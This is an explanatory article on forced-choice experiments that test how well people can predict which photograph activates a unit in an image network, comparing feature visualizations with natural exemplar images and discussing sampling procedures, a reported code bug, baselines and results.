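# Forced-choice experiments that measure how well people can interpret units in image models

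## What does the task ask people to do, and why was it devised?

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and computes an output, such as a label for the main object. It does this through a series of layers, each containing many components that respond strongly to some pictures and weakly to others. Anyone who wants to know how the model works will eventually ask what one of these components responds to. Forced-choice experiments measure how well people can tell. A participant looks at images that characterise the component, then at two new images, and chooses the one they think activates it more. Researchers use the share of correct choices as a measure of how interpretable the component is.

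Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen introduced the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). The preprint appeared in October 2020 and the conference version in 2021, so the study may be cited with either year.

### Units and their activations

The network in that study was Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network slides small filters across its input. At each position, a filter produces a number that is high when the local content matches the filter. The numbers from all positions form a grid called a feature map or channel. Filters in later layers run over the feature maps of earlier layers instead of raw pixels, so feature maps in earlier layers tend to respond to stripes,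 colour or texture, and those in later layers to objects and parts of objects.

A grid of numbers is awkward if the aim is to rank images from "drives this component hard" to "leaves it cold". Borowski and colleagues therefore averaged each feature map over its positions. If A(x, y) is the value at position (x, y) of a map with H rows and W columns, the image's score is

a = (1 / HW) · Σ A(x, y), summed over all positions.

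In this line of work, a *unit* is one feature map summarised in this way, and its *activation* for an image is the number a. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues use "unit" in this sense in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), while the earlier paper mostly uses "feature map".

Because the activation is an average over positions, a small, intense match and a faint one spread over the whole picture can count the same. On a grid of 14 by 14 positions, a response of 196 at a single spot and zero elsewhere gives an activation of 1, and so does a response of 1 everywhere. Activations can also be negative, because Borowski and colleagues measured them before the network sets negative values to zero. The images at the bottom of a unit's range therefore push the average below zero rather than just lacking what the unit responds to, and they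 often have something in common with one another.

### Two ways to show what a unit responds to

The simplest way to characterise a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at both ends of the list. The photographs at the ends are called *natural exemplars*. They are easy to take in and are the kind of input the network normally receives. Their weakness is that things in photographs occur together. If a unit's top nine photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the face, only to the eyes, or to the fur, and the photographs alone may not show which.

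*Feature visualization* tries to avoid this problem by generating an image for the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the version that the forced-choice studies tested. It starts from random noise. Because a neural network is differentiable with respect to its input, one can compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. After many steps, the noise becomes an image that strongly activates the unit. Adjusting the pixels in the opposite direction produces an image that lowers the activation. The target can be a single position in a feature map or the whole map. The forced-choice studies use the whole map, to match the averaged activation.

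Without constraints, optimisation yields mostly high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore penalise fine-grained variation between neighbouring pixels, shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive, or tie the result to a learned model of what photographs look like. They can also add a term that pushes several images for the same unit to differ from each other, which can reveal different aspects of what it responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is worth this work because it separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies those causes. However, people choose the constraints, and it is hard to tell how much of a good-looking image comes from them rather than from the unit. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that dataset examples have the big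 advantage of covering the whole range of activations, while optimisation generally shows only the extremes.

Some units are hard to illustrate with either method because they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of content. Olah and colleagues display one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a similar neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and adds that, as far as anyone can tell, no underlying feature shared by cats and cars explains it. Borowski and colleagues call such units *polysemantic*, a term they take from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah and others on tracing computations through a network. These units can mislead participants in a forced-choice experiment. If eight of nine reference photographs show cats and the strongly activating query shows a car, a participant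 who has drawn the sensible conclusion from the references may well get the trial wrong.

### One trial

In the basic version of the task, the participant sees twenty images on a screen. Nine reference images on the left activate a unit very weakly (the minimally activating images), and nine on the right activate it very strongly (the maximally activating images). Depending on the block of trials, the references are all feature visualizations or all photographs, and in a third kind of block there are no references. The two *query images* appear between the two groups. They are always photographs, because explanations of a network are usually meant to show what it does with natural inputs. A sampling procedure selects one query image from the top of the unit's range of activations and the other from the bottom, and also keeps different participants from seeing the same pictures.

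In the conference slides by Borowski and colleagues, the question is "Which of the two images at the center is also a strongly activating image?" The numbers 1, 2 and 3 appear under each query image and stand for not confident, somewhat confident and very confident. Participants click one of the six numbers to give both their choice and their confidence in it. There is no time limit, but the software records their response time. A green frame then marks the correct image, and the next trial begins with a different unit.

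For one unit in a low layer, for example, the photographs on one side of the screen have mostly horizontal stripes and those on the other side mostly vertical ones. A participant who notices this only has to check which way the stripes run in the two query images. Nobody tells the participant that stripes matter, or which layer the unit belongs to. For other units the contrast might be dogs against humans, or round shapes against angular ones, and for some it is hard to name.

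People with no background in neural networks got a simpler explanation of the task. The first author told them that the maximally activating images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and the minimally activating ones its "non-favorite images", and asked which of the two images in the middle would also be a favourite. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the idea when they moved to online participants in 2021, and described images that a machine "favored". Almost anyone can take part with this wording because it doesn't mention activations. It also doesn't specify what a preference might be based on, and participants reported relying on colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects.

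Borowski and colleagues included practice trials and a few *catch trials* alongside the main trials. In a catch trial, one query image is a copy of one of the references. The answer is obvious, so a participant who misses several of these trials has probably stopped paying attention.

### Why force a choice?

Showing people a feature visualization and asking whether it makes sense would be quicker, but no answer could be wrong. Two people may see the same thing in an image and still answer differently because one is more easily satisfied. An attractive picture may also satisfy them both while telling them nothing true about the unit.

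Psychophysicists have long worked on this problem. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, define psychophysics as the quantitative study of how controlled stimuli relate to the responses they elicit in a subject. A standard tool in the field is the *two-alternative forced choice*, in which the subject must pick one of two options, exactly one of which is correct. RichardWebster and colleagues describe a variant called match-to-sample, in which an observer sees a sample and then chooses which of two alternatives matches it best, with or without being told what counts as a match. The unit task is close to this variant. The reference images are the sample, and participants must work out for themselves what counts as a match.

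The forced-choice format is useful because everyone has to pick one image, so scores don't depend on how much evidence a person wants before saying "yes, I see it". The correct answer is the query image with the higher activation, regardless of what the participant or the experimenter thinks of the pictures. Someone who has learned nothing from the references will still be right half the time, so scores can be compared with a chance level of 0.5.

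A correct answer in a forced-choice task doesn't show whether the participant recognised it or guessed. If a person recognises the answer in 60 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected proportion correct is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, but someone with a vague but useful hunch on every trial could also score 0.8. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), where people name what they see in degraded images, addresses this by adding a "Cannot tell" button to the list of answers. Borowski and colleagues offered no such option, but their confidence scale partly serves the same purpose, since a participant who is guessing can click on 1.

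Psychophysicists normally vary the strength of a stimulus in steps and trace how performance falls off, which yields a curve and a threshold. In the first study, Borowski and colleagues took query images only from the two extremes, so they obtained one point per condition. Later work used finer gradations.

### What prompted it

By 2020 feature visualizations had become a standard tool. Researchers relied on them in long investigations of single networks, and some held that the features they depict could be studied as rigorously as anything in natural science. But published examples were often hand-picked, and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had asked in 2015 whether they were representative of a network's units in general. Another worry was that engineers had tuned the method's constraints until its images looked interpretable. People on both sides mostly settled these questions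 by looking at the images.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the most general version of this complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, arguing that the field relies too heavily on intuition. They say visualizations make this worse because a vivid image makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network accurately. Researchers inspecting the images can then see what they already believed, as in a Rorschach test. One example, borrowed from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to white noise. A method that searches for its "optimal" input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static the neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos recommend falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative evidence instead of anecdotes, and controlled experiments with human subjects whenever a method is meant to inform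 people.

Borowski and colleagues cite this criticism, and their experiment addresses several of its points. The experiment is very unlikely to have been designed as a reply, since the two preprints came out in the same month. More likely, both groups were reacting to the same situation. The experiment tests two predictions that could have failed. If feature visualizations tell people what a unit responds to, then people who see them should predict activations better than people who see no references, and arguably better than people who see plain photographs.

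The task fits another part of Leavitt and Morcos's argument poorly. They wanted hypotheses about how the network functions, and they doubted that the properties of single units explain much about that. They review experiments in which networks lost little or no performance without units selective for particular classes of image. The forced-choice task doesn't address this doubt, because it measures whether a person can predict a unit's responses, and a perfectly predictable unit may contribute nothing to what the network does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which adopts their standard, finds that methods that intervene on a network's internals come closer to meeting it, but they too have structural limits.

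The form of the task has a separate origin in *forward simulation*, an experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They had complained that most evaluation of interpretability rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. (They also proposed a "binary forced choice", but in that experiment people see two explanations and choose the better one.) The reasoning behind forward simulation is that someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. Prediction is only one part of understanding, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes while using the method, but it can be scored.

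Earlier studies of this kind asked people to predict a model's final decision, such as the label it would give a photograph. Borowski and colleagues say theirs was the first to ask about units in the middle of the network. Unlike a label, an activation of 3.7 would mean little to participants, so they predict only which of two images activates the unit more. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that explanations in existing tests often give away the output, which makes the prediction trivial. Asking about units avoids this problem, because reference images don't reveal the answer for a new photograph so directly. However, Borowski and colleagues note on their project page that the question comes down to which image in the centre is more similar to the reference images on the right. A person might judge that similarity without forming an idea of what the unit responds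 to.

The task was also deliberately designed to help people succeed. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, as an estimate of the most that the reference images could convey. They therefore used extreme query images, showed nine references on each side (participants in pilot runs preferred nine to four), set no time limit and gave feedback after every trial. They also wanted their findings to apply broadly, so they drew units from many layers instead of concentrating on those with the most striking images. A poor score under such favorable conditions would have been strong evidence against the images' usefulness, but a good score is harder to interpret because we can infer little from it about most images, which fall in the middle of a unit's range. Borowski and colleagues list this among their caveats, and add that the task can't be used to judge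 how helpful the images would be for other purposes, such as comparing networks.

The method nevertheless came to be used for comparing networks. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) first changed the query images to two copies of one photograph, each with a different patch covered, to test whether people understand what causes an activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then used the original task on nine models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, survey later work that replaced the participants with a computed measure of perceptual similarity and used a similar protocol to ask whether single units are the right thing to test. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), people match whole clusters of 24 images. Colin and colleagues also ran a control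 experiment on whether participants can succeed by ruling out the wrong image, and proposed two tasks with no second image to rule out.

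## How are the reference and query images chosen?

All the photographs in a trial come from the two ends of one ranked list. The trial's difficulty depends partly on which ranks the experimenters use and which participants see which pictures. Borowski and colleagues devised a procedure for making these choices, and the 2023 comparison of nine models used a close variant of it. Synthetic references need a separate procedure because the experimenters have to make them.

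### Dealing out the photographs

Borowski and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled pictures that developers hold back when they train a network on the rest. For each unit they went through four steps:

1. They scaled every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224, ran the result through the network and recorded the unit's activation.
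2. They sorted the photographs by activation and kept the (9 + 1) × 20 = 200 highest and the 200 lowest. The 9 stands for the references on one side of the screen, the 1 for the query image, and the 20 for the number of separate sets, or batches, that they wanted.
3. They cut each group of 200 into ten blocks of 20, so that ranks 1 to 20 formed one block, ranks 21 to 40 the next, and so on down to ranks 181 to 200.
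4. They shuffled each block and dealt one photograph from it to each of the 20 batches.

Each batch holds ten photographs from the top of the list and ten from the bottom. In each group of ten, nine are references and one is a query. For example, the ten from the top might be those ranked 7, 33, 41, 78, 92, 115, 127, 150, 179 and 196. The 200 photographs at each end make up 0.4 per cent of the validation set, so 99.2 per cent of the set never appears in a trial for a given unit.

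Dealing from blocks gives everyone references of about the same strength. If the query is the most extreme photograph in each batch, as the design intended, the nine references have an average rank between 101 and 120 in every batch. Cutting the list into consecutive tens would have given the references an average rank of 6 in the first batch and 196 in the last. Some participants would then have seen much stronger examples than others, making it hard to separate differences between people from differences between their pictures.

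Borowski and colleagues give two reasons for making many batches of photographs instead of showing everyone the same twenty. First, they wanted a general impression of the method that depended as little as possible on single images. Second, the photograph that activates a unit most strongly may be atypical, and if every participant saw it as the query, all their answers for that unit would depend on it.

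The other reason is that their Experiment I tested each of ten people on the same units under three conditions: natural references, synthetic references and no references. The software revealed the correct answer after every trial, so a participant who saw the same pair of queries again could have remembered the answer. To avoid this, the experimenters moved each participant along one batch for each condition. Participant 4, for example, got the queries of batch 4 when there were no references, the queries and references of batch 5 in the natural condition, and the queries of batch 6 in the synthetic condition.

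The paper acknowledges that the batches add variability. When two participants give different answers for a unit, the difference may come from the participants or from the images. Experiment I collected only ten answers per unit in each condition, each to a different pair of query images, so its data can't separate the two causes. In Experiment II, which compared lay and expert participants, both groups saw the same images, so the images can't explain a difference between the groups.

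### An error in the dealing

Borowski and colleagues report in a footnote that they found a bug in their code after running both experiments. The code put every tenth image of the sorted list into the same batch instead of every twentieth, so they used 110 different images instead of the planned 200. The minimally activating query still came from the 20 least activating photographs, but the maximally activating query came from ranks 91 to 110, and ranks 111 to 200 went unused.

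These numbers are consistent if we ignore the shuffling. With steps of ten, batch 1 gets ranks 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91, and batch 20 gets ranks 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 110, for a total of 110 images. If the code then took the first image of each batch as the query for the bottom end of the list and the last image as the query for the top end, the queries' ranks match those in the footnote exactly.

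According to the caption of the figure that illustrates the sampling, the query images always come from the most extreme blocks, to give participants the best possible signal. According to the footnote, this is true only of the minimally activating query. The footnote is the better guide to what participants saw, since it describes what the authors learned about their code afterwards, while the caption seems to describe the plan. The wrong step size also can't fully explain why the maximally activating query came from a less extreme block. If the code had stepped by 20 and still taken the last image of each batch, that query would have come from ranks 181 to 200, which is even further from the most extreme block.

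None of this affects the results much. Rank 110 out of 50,000 is still in the top 0.25%, and queries were chosen the same way in the natural and synthetic conditions, so the bug gives neither an advantage. If it affected the scores at all, it probably lowered them slightly, because a somewhat weaker query is harder to recognise.

The bug also made batches overlap. With steps of ten, batches 1 and 11 share nine of their ten images at each end, and an image that is a query in one can be a reference in the other. But Experiment I needed only twelve batches, because its ten participants each used three neighbouring ones. It therefore included only two such pairs, and no participant used both batches in a pair. The error matters more for reproducing the study or stating exactly how extreme the "maximally activating" images were.

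### The variant used for nine models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took their photographs from ImageNet's training set, which has more than a million pictures, instead of the validation set. Two hundred photographs are 0.4 per cent of the validation set but less than 0.02 per cent of the training set, so the images they used were more extreme relative to the pool they came from.

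They prepared t different trials for each unit. According to the conference version of the appendix, they took the top 9t photographs as candidate references and the next t as queries. They then divided the candidates into nine groups of t and drew one photograph from each group for every trial, without replacement. They did the same at the bottom of the list. This is the first study's procedure, except that the position of the queries is stated explicitly. With t = 20, the references come from ranks 1 to 180 and the queries from ranks 181 to 200. The first study's code would have taken its maximal queries from those same ranks, 181 to 200, if the step size had been right.

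Another version of the same appendix gives the opposite order, with the top t photographs as queries and the references drawn from those that follow. That order is more consistent with the main text of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which describes the queries as the most and least activating samples in the dataset. The descriptions can't all be literally right, but the difference is probably small in practice because either order takes the queries from a tiny fraction of the training set. The order could matter for a unit whose activations drop steeply over the first few dozen photographs.

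The appendix also uses t confusingly, both for the 20 trials per unit that the experimenters created and for the 10 that they used, with the rest kept as spares for a later experiment. The data must cover 10 trials per unit, because 30 participants saw each unit and three of them answered each trial.

Thirty answers give a steadier estimate than the ten per condition in Experiment I. If people answer correctly with probability p and their answers are independent, the standard deviation of the proportion correct in n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, this is about 0.13 with ten answers and 0.07 with thirty. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose thirty because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of 0.1. However, each set of pictures is shown to three people, who are likely to make the same mistake if the pictures are misleading, so the true uncertainty for a single unit is probably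 somewhat larger than the formula gives. But repeating the trials makes it possible to see whether people disagree about a unit because of the particular photographs, which the first study's design did not allow.

In a further experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel moved the queries inwards for two of their models while leaving the references where they were.

### Making the synthetic references

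The synthetic images in both studies come from the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert with the *channel objective*, which uses the whole feature map as the target. Borowski and colleagues kept the method's published settings.

To keep the nine images for a unit from looking alike, the experimenters generated them together and used the optional term that rewards differences, called the *diversity term*. In outline, the optimisation looks for images x₁ to x₉ that maximise

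a(x₁) + … + a(x₉) + λ · D(x₁, …, x₉),

where a is the unit's activation, D grows as the images become less alike, and λ is a weight that sets how much diversity counts. For the minimally activating images the activations enter with a minus sign. The term matters most for polysemantic units, where all nine images might otherwise show the one kind of content that is easiest to optimise. A large λ has a price, because the optimisation then gives up some activation to make the pictures differ.

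In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues had up to twenty sets of reference photographs for each unit but only one set of synthetic references at each end. They generated ten images per set by mistake and used nine. In the synthetic condition, only the queries changed from one participant to the next. Using a single set gave weaker protection against unlucky pictures than the batches of photographs did, and if the optimisation went badly for a unit, it affected all ten participants.

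The synthetic images also activate the units more strongly than the selected photographs do, almost always by about a factor of ten, so participants in the two conditions may have been looking at different parts of the unit's range. The experimenters tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images looked no more like photographs, had much lower colour contrast, and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Matching the activations would have made the comparison nominally fairer but given participants worse images, so the experiments used the fully optimised ones.

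The published settings may not have suited every unit. For the low-layer unit with horizontal stripes at one end of its range and vertical ones at the other, the contrast was clear in the natural references, but the lines in the synthetic ones seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work better for low layers than for high ones, but their data didn't show this. They suggest that the diversity term and the lack of settings tailored to each layer may have contributed. If so, some of the disadvantage of synthetic images in their study came from the settings they used, and better ones might reduce it.

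Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel wanted to compare models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, but earlier work had tuned the method mainly for GoogLeNet, the network in the first study. They found that the same settings did not carry over to other networks, and that the best values, as judged by the first authors, could differ even between two units in one layer. A fixed setting would have favoured some models over others, so they set the number of optimisation steps and the diversity weight separately for each unit.

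They ran the optimisation for at least 2,500 steps and tracked the size of the gradient, which indicates how much a small change to the pixels can still increase the activation. They averaged the gradient size over a sliding window and stopped once the latest window's average was larger than the previous one's, which meant the gradient had stopped shrinking.

To choose the diversity weight, they first recorded the highest and lowest activations that any photograph in the dataset produced for the unit. They then generated images without the diversity term and checked that these activated the unit more strongly than the photographs did. Next, they looked for the largest weight at which the images still passed this test, starting from 1 and multiplying by ten until the images failed. If 1, 10 and 100 worked and 1,000 did not, they halved the interval between 100 and 1,000 six times, which narrowed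 it to a range of about 14. If none of the values tried during the halving worked, they used the last weight known to work, which is 100 in this example. Each batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a single graphics card, and the procedure needs many batches per unit.

Every synthetic reference in the 2023 study is therefore at least as extreme as the most extreme photograph, and as varied as that condition allows. This answers the complaint that the experimenters had tuned the method for only one network. People may still find the images hard to interpret, because the search checks only activation and variety. It also sets the diversity weight as high as it can, although the first study had named the diversity term as one possible cause of its confusing images.

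Two of the nine models had no synthetic condition. These were *vision transformers*, networks that cut a picture into patches and pass information between them. In principle one can optimise an image for a transformer unit in the same way, but when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried this, they got no visually coherent images. Amin Ghiasi and colleagues had published an adaptation for transformers that does seem to produce intelligible pictures, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel think this amounts to a random search for pictures that happen to activate the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible.

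They left the transformers out of the synthetic condition. This is defensible, because the method for synthesizing images for transformers is unsettled, and a low score would have reflected the method more than the units. Their comparison of synthetic and natural references therefore covers only seven convolutional networks. Natural exemplars don't have this problem, since ranking photographs only requires running them through the model.

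### How many images, and from which end?

Some researchers who publish feature visualizations print a single maximally activating image per unit, some print several, and a few add minimally activating images. In Experiment II, Borowski and colleagues tested whether this choice matters, using 23 participants. They varied the number of reference images of each kind (one or nine) and whether participants saw only maximally activating images or minimally activating ones as well, which gave four presentation schemes. Participants saw the two query images in all four.

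Each participant answered 20 main trials per scheme with natural references and 20 with synthetic ones, for 160 in total. The units came in four sets of 20, drawn from five layers. The pairing of sets with schemes varied between participants, so a scheme couldn't score higher just because it had easier units.

Given only one maximally activating image, participants chose correctly in 73 per cent of trials when it was a photograph and 64 per cent when it was synthetic. The 64 per cent comes from the results section, and the abstract gives 65 per cent, presumably because of rounding. The margins, which span two standard errors, are 4 and 5 percentage points, so both scores are clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People can therefore learn something about a unit from one image, and they learn more from a photograph than from a synthetic image.

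Participants scored higher when they saw nine reference images instead of one, and when they saw minimally activating images as well as maximally activating ones. This was true for both photographs and synthetic images, although not every difference between individual schemes was statistically significant. Scores rose more with photographs, and their lead over synthetic images grew from about 9 percentage points to 19 when participants saw nine maximally and nine minimally activating images.

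A likely reason is that extra photographs help participants separate features that occur together. In an example from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, a unit responds to feathers. A single photograph of a bird would leave the beak, the claws and the blue sky as candidates too. With nine photographs, a participant can discard whatever appears in only some of them. If one bird stands on grass and another flies, the background is probably irrelevant, but beaks remain a candidate as long as every picture shows a bird's head. Minimally activating images can narrow the choice further, because a property that appears in both the maximally and minimally activating images is unlikely to be what the unit responds to.

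The smaller gain for synthetic images may come from how they were made. Borowski and colleagues applied the diversity term only when they needed more than one synthetic image per side, so moving from one image to nine also changed how the images were optimised. If the diversity term made each image harder to read, that may have partly offset the benefit of the extra images. The gain would also be smaller if optimisation isolates causes, as Olah and colleagues argue, because further images would have less ambiguity to remove. But that explanation fits badly with the fact that one synthetic image did worse than one photograph, since an image that isolated the cause of the activation should have done better.

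With one reference per side, each batch needs only two images from each end, a reference and a query, so the design also drew them from a narrower set, the top and bottom 40 photographs instead of 200. The single reference was therefore a more extreme example, on average, than the nine. Any effect of this should have helped the one-image scheme, which makes the advantage of nine images more convincing.

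Borowski and colleagues varied the minimally activating images in Experiment II partly because some participants in Experiment I had said that comparing the two groups of references was a crucial clue. In their results, they report that three participants stressed how important the minimally activating images had been for their decisions. Three is a small number, and people don't always know what guided their choices, but the higher scores with both kinds of image also suggest that the minimally activating images helped.

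Because of these results, the paper recommends showing many minimally and maximally activating images when the goal is the best performance or when building software for inspecting networks. The 2023 study also used this layout, with nine references of each kind. It is less clear whether the layout is equally good for measuring understanding, because a minimally activating image can either sharpen a participant's idea of what the unit responds to or let them rule out one of the queries without having such an idea. Colin and colleagues reprint a trial in which the minimally activating images make it clear that the unit is not a corn detector, but what it does detect is still hard to describe.

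## How well do people do, and against which baselines?

In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues had ten people do the task with photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references. Participants chose the more strongly activating query image in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing (the paper shows this score only in a bar chart, without a number). The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline for feature visualization, and they write that they were surprised the photographs helped more.

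### The design of Experiment I

All ten participants were familiar with convolutional networks, and most also knew feature visualization techniques. None knew the aim of the study. They judged 45 units of Inception V1, a network with nine *Inception modules*, each of which sends the same input through four parallel branches. Three branches are named after the size of their filters (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions). The fourth, the pooling branch, first summarises each small neighbourhood of its input. The experimenters drew one unit at random from every branch of every module (36 units) and hand-picked one more from each module (9 units).

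Each participant judged every unit once in each condition, which gave 135 main trials per person and 450 answers per condition. Trials without references came at the beginning and end of the session. Synthetic and natural blocks alternated in between, and the order of the two kinds varied between participants. People received feedback after each trial and may have improved with practice, so this arrangement kept practice from favouring either kind of reference. Because the same people worked in all three conditions, differences in their general skill don't affect the comparison, and a small group can be enough.

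The margins are two standard errors of the participants' average scores. For synthetic references, one standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the ten participants' individual scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Luck alone would produce almost the same spread among equally skilled people, since √(0.82 × 0.18 / 45) is also about 0.06. There is therefore little sign that some participants were much better at the task than others. The margins describe how the averages might change with other participants, but not how they might change with other units.

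Inattention explains few of the errors. Participants missed only two of the 180 catch trials in Experiment I.

### What each baseline rules out

A score well above 50 per cent rules out guessing. Someone who guesses on 45 trials will get 37 or more right, or 82 per cent, less than once in 100,000 attempts. But it doesn't show where the participant's information came from, and some of it might come from the query images themselves. Busy, high-contrast pictures might activate most units more than plain ones do, or people might recognise the sort of photograph that tends to end up at the bottom of a unit's range. A participant who used such cues could do well without looking at the references.

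Participants in the no-reference condition saw the same kind of query pairs and got the same feedback, but had no reference images to compare them with. They stayed close to chance, so a general preference for one kind of picture can't explain much of the 82 or 92 per cent accuracy.

In other tasks the no-reference score can be well above 50 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two covered patches changed a unit's activation less. Participants without references were right in 60 ± 3% of trials, and those with synthetic references in only 68 ± 4%. The synthetic references therefore added 8 percentage points to the no-reference score, although the result was 18 points above guessing. In Experiment I the no-reference score is close to the guessing level, so the choice of baseline makes little difference.

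Participants could also have remembered pictures instead of using the references. At the end of Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues repeated six trials from each condition. Scores on the repeated trials rose most in the no-reference condition, and many participants said afterwards that they remembered the trials. This supports the decision to give each participant different query images in each condition.

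Natural exemplars are a more demanding baseline, because they show whether a method is better than showing people examples. Feature visualization takes much more work than ranking photographs, so it should give people information that the photographs don't, but in Experiment I it gave them less. Borowski and colleagues point out that many versions of feature visualization include constraints meant to make the results look more like natural images, and ask whether natural images might be enough.

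Some studies have only one of these baselines. In their survey of earlier experiments on explanations, Borowski and colleagues list two, by Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) and Ramamurthy and colleagues (2020), that compared explanation methods only with each other. Such a comparison can show which method people do better with, but not whether any of them helps. A study that compares one method only with no explanation can show that the method helps, but not whether it helps more than a few well-chosen examples would. Without the natural condition, Experiment I would have made feature visualization look successful, because people scored about 30 points above chance with it.

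The baseline also matters when reading summaries of this work. The Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in an online overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than simple baselines. For Experiment I, this holds only against natural exemplars, since people did far better with synthetic references than with none.

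None of these baselines shows whether participants understood the unit or only matched images. Distinguishing the two requires a control with uninformative references, which Colin and colleagues ran later.

### The same comparison with other people and units

One scheme in Experiment II had the same layout as Experiment I, with nine maximally and nine minimally activating references. In this scheme, participants scored 91 ± 3% with photographs, almost the same as in Experiment I, and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images, which was ten points lower. The gap between the two image types therefore almost doubled.

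People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four presentation schemes of Experiment II, and a test across the whole experiment found a very large effect of reference type (F(1,21) = 230.2, p < .001). Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison online with some of the original units and again found photographs more informative. It is therefore well established that people do better with photographs, but how well they score with synthetic images is much less certain.

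A change in the sample of people would be very unlikely to produce a ten-point fall on its own. Each synthetic score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 2.8, and the fall is about three and a half times that. Experiment II included 13 lay participants as well as ten experts, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants missed 13 of 736 catch trials, too few for inattention to explain the fall.

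Experiment II also used a different set of units, 80 chosen at random from five modules. Experiment I included nine hand-picked units, but these can explain only part of the difference. Even if participants had answered every trial on those nine correctly and scored 72 per cent on the other 36 with synthetic references, the average would have been 77.6 per cent, well short of 82. The mix of layers may also have contributed. Participants found the lowest and highest modules slightly harder than the rest, and these two supplied two ninths of the units in Experiment I but two fifths in Experiment II. If participants scored 15 points lower on units in these modules than on the others, the change in mix would lower the average by just under three points.

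The published margins leave out variation between units, and including it makes the fall less surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that the units' true scores with synthetic references have a standard deviation of 15 points. Adding this to the variation between people raises the standard error of the difference from 2.8 to about 4 points, which makes the fall about two and a half standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, so several causes probably acted together. One might be that participants in Experiment II had to switch between four layouts and had only 20 synthetic trials in this one, compared with 45 in Experiment I.

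According to the published lists of units, one of the four sets in Experiment II contains the same 20 units that Experiment I drew at random from those five modules. If the synthetic score also fell for these units, differences between units can't be the whole explanation. This check would be rough, because only about six participants saw that set in the matching layout.

The synthetic score is less stable, perhaps because optimisation gives a clear picture for one unit and a confusing one for the next, whereas ranking photographs works the same way for every unit and always returns real examples. Participants also made so few errors with photographs that scores could not differ much between units. The 82 per cent in the abstract is therefore best read as an estimate from one set of units, and scores for a similar set might well be in the seventies.

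### Differences between layers and units

Borowski and colleagues found that people scored reasonably high in most layers and in all four types of branch, and that they scored higher with photographs in most of these. Scores showed no clear trend with depth, except that the lowest and highest modules were slightly harder. This suggests that people can match stripes and textures about as well as they match object parts.

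Experiment I could have detected only large differences between layers. It tested five units per module, which gives 50 answers per module in each condition. At a score of 82 per cent, the standard error for a module is more than 5 points, even ignoring differences between its units, so two modules would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be clear. Experiment II tested 16 units in each of its five modules and showed a similar pattern, which makes it more believable that there is no strong trend across layers.

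Scores for single units varied more. For some units, all ten participants answered correctly with each kind of reference, and these units tended to show clear object parts or shapes. Only four out of ten answered correctly for the hardest unit with synthetic references, which was in the 5 × 5 branch of a middle module, and for the hardest unit with photographs, which was in the 5 × 5 branch of the last module. For each of these two units, nine out of ten participants answered correctly when they saw the other kind of reference.

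With only ten answers per unit, some extreme scores will occur by luck. But if every unit had a true score of 92 per cent with photographs, four or fewer correct answers out of ten would occur about once in 24,000 units, so this unit's photographs do seem to have been misleading. The unit itself is not uninterpretable, since people could predict it from synthetic images. A score in this task depends on both the unit and the particular pictures used to show it, which is easy to forget when researchers use the score to measure how interpretable the unit is.

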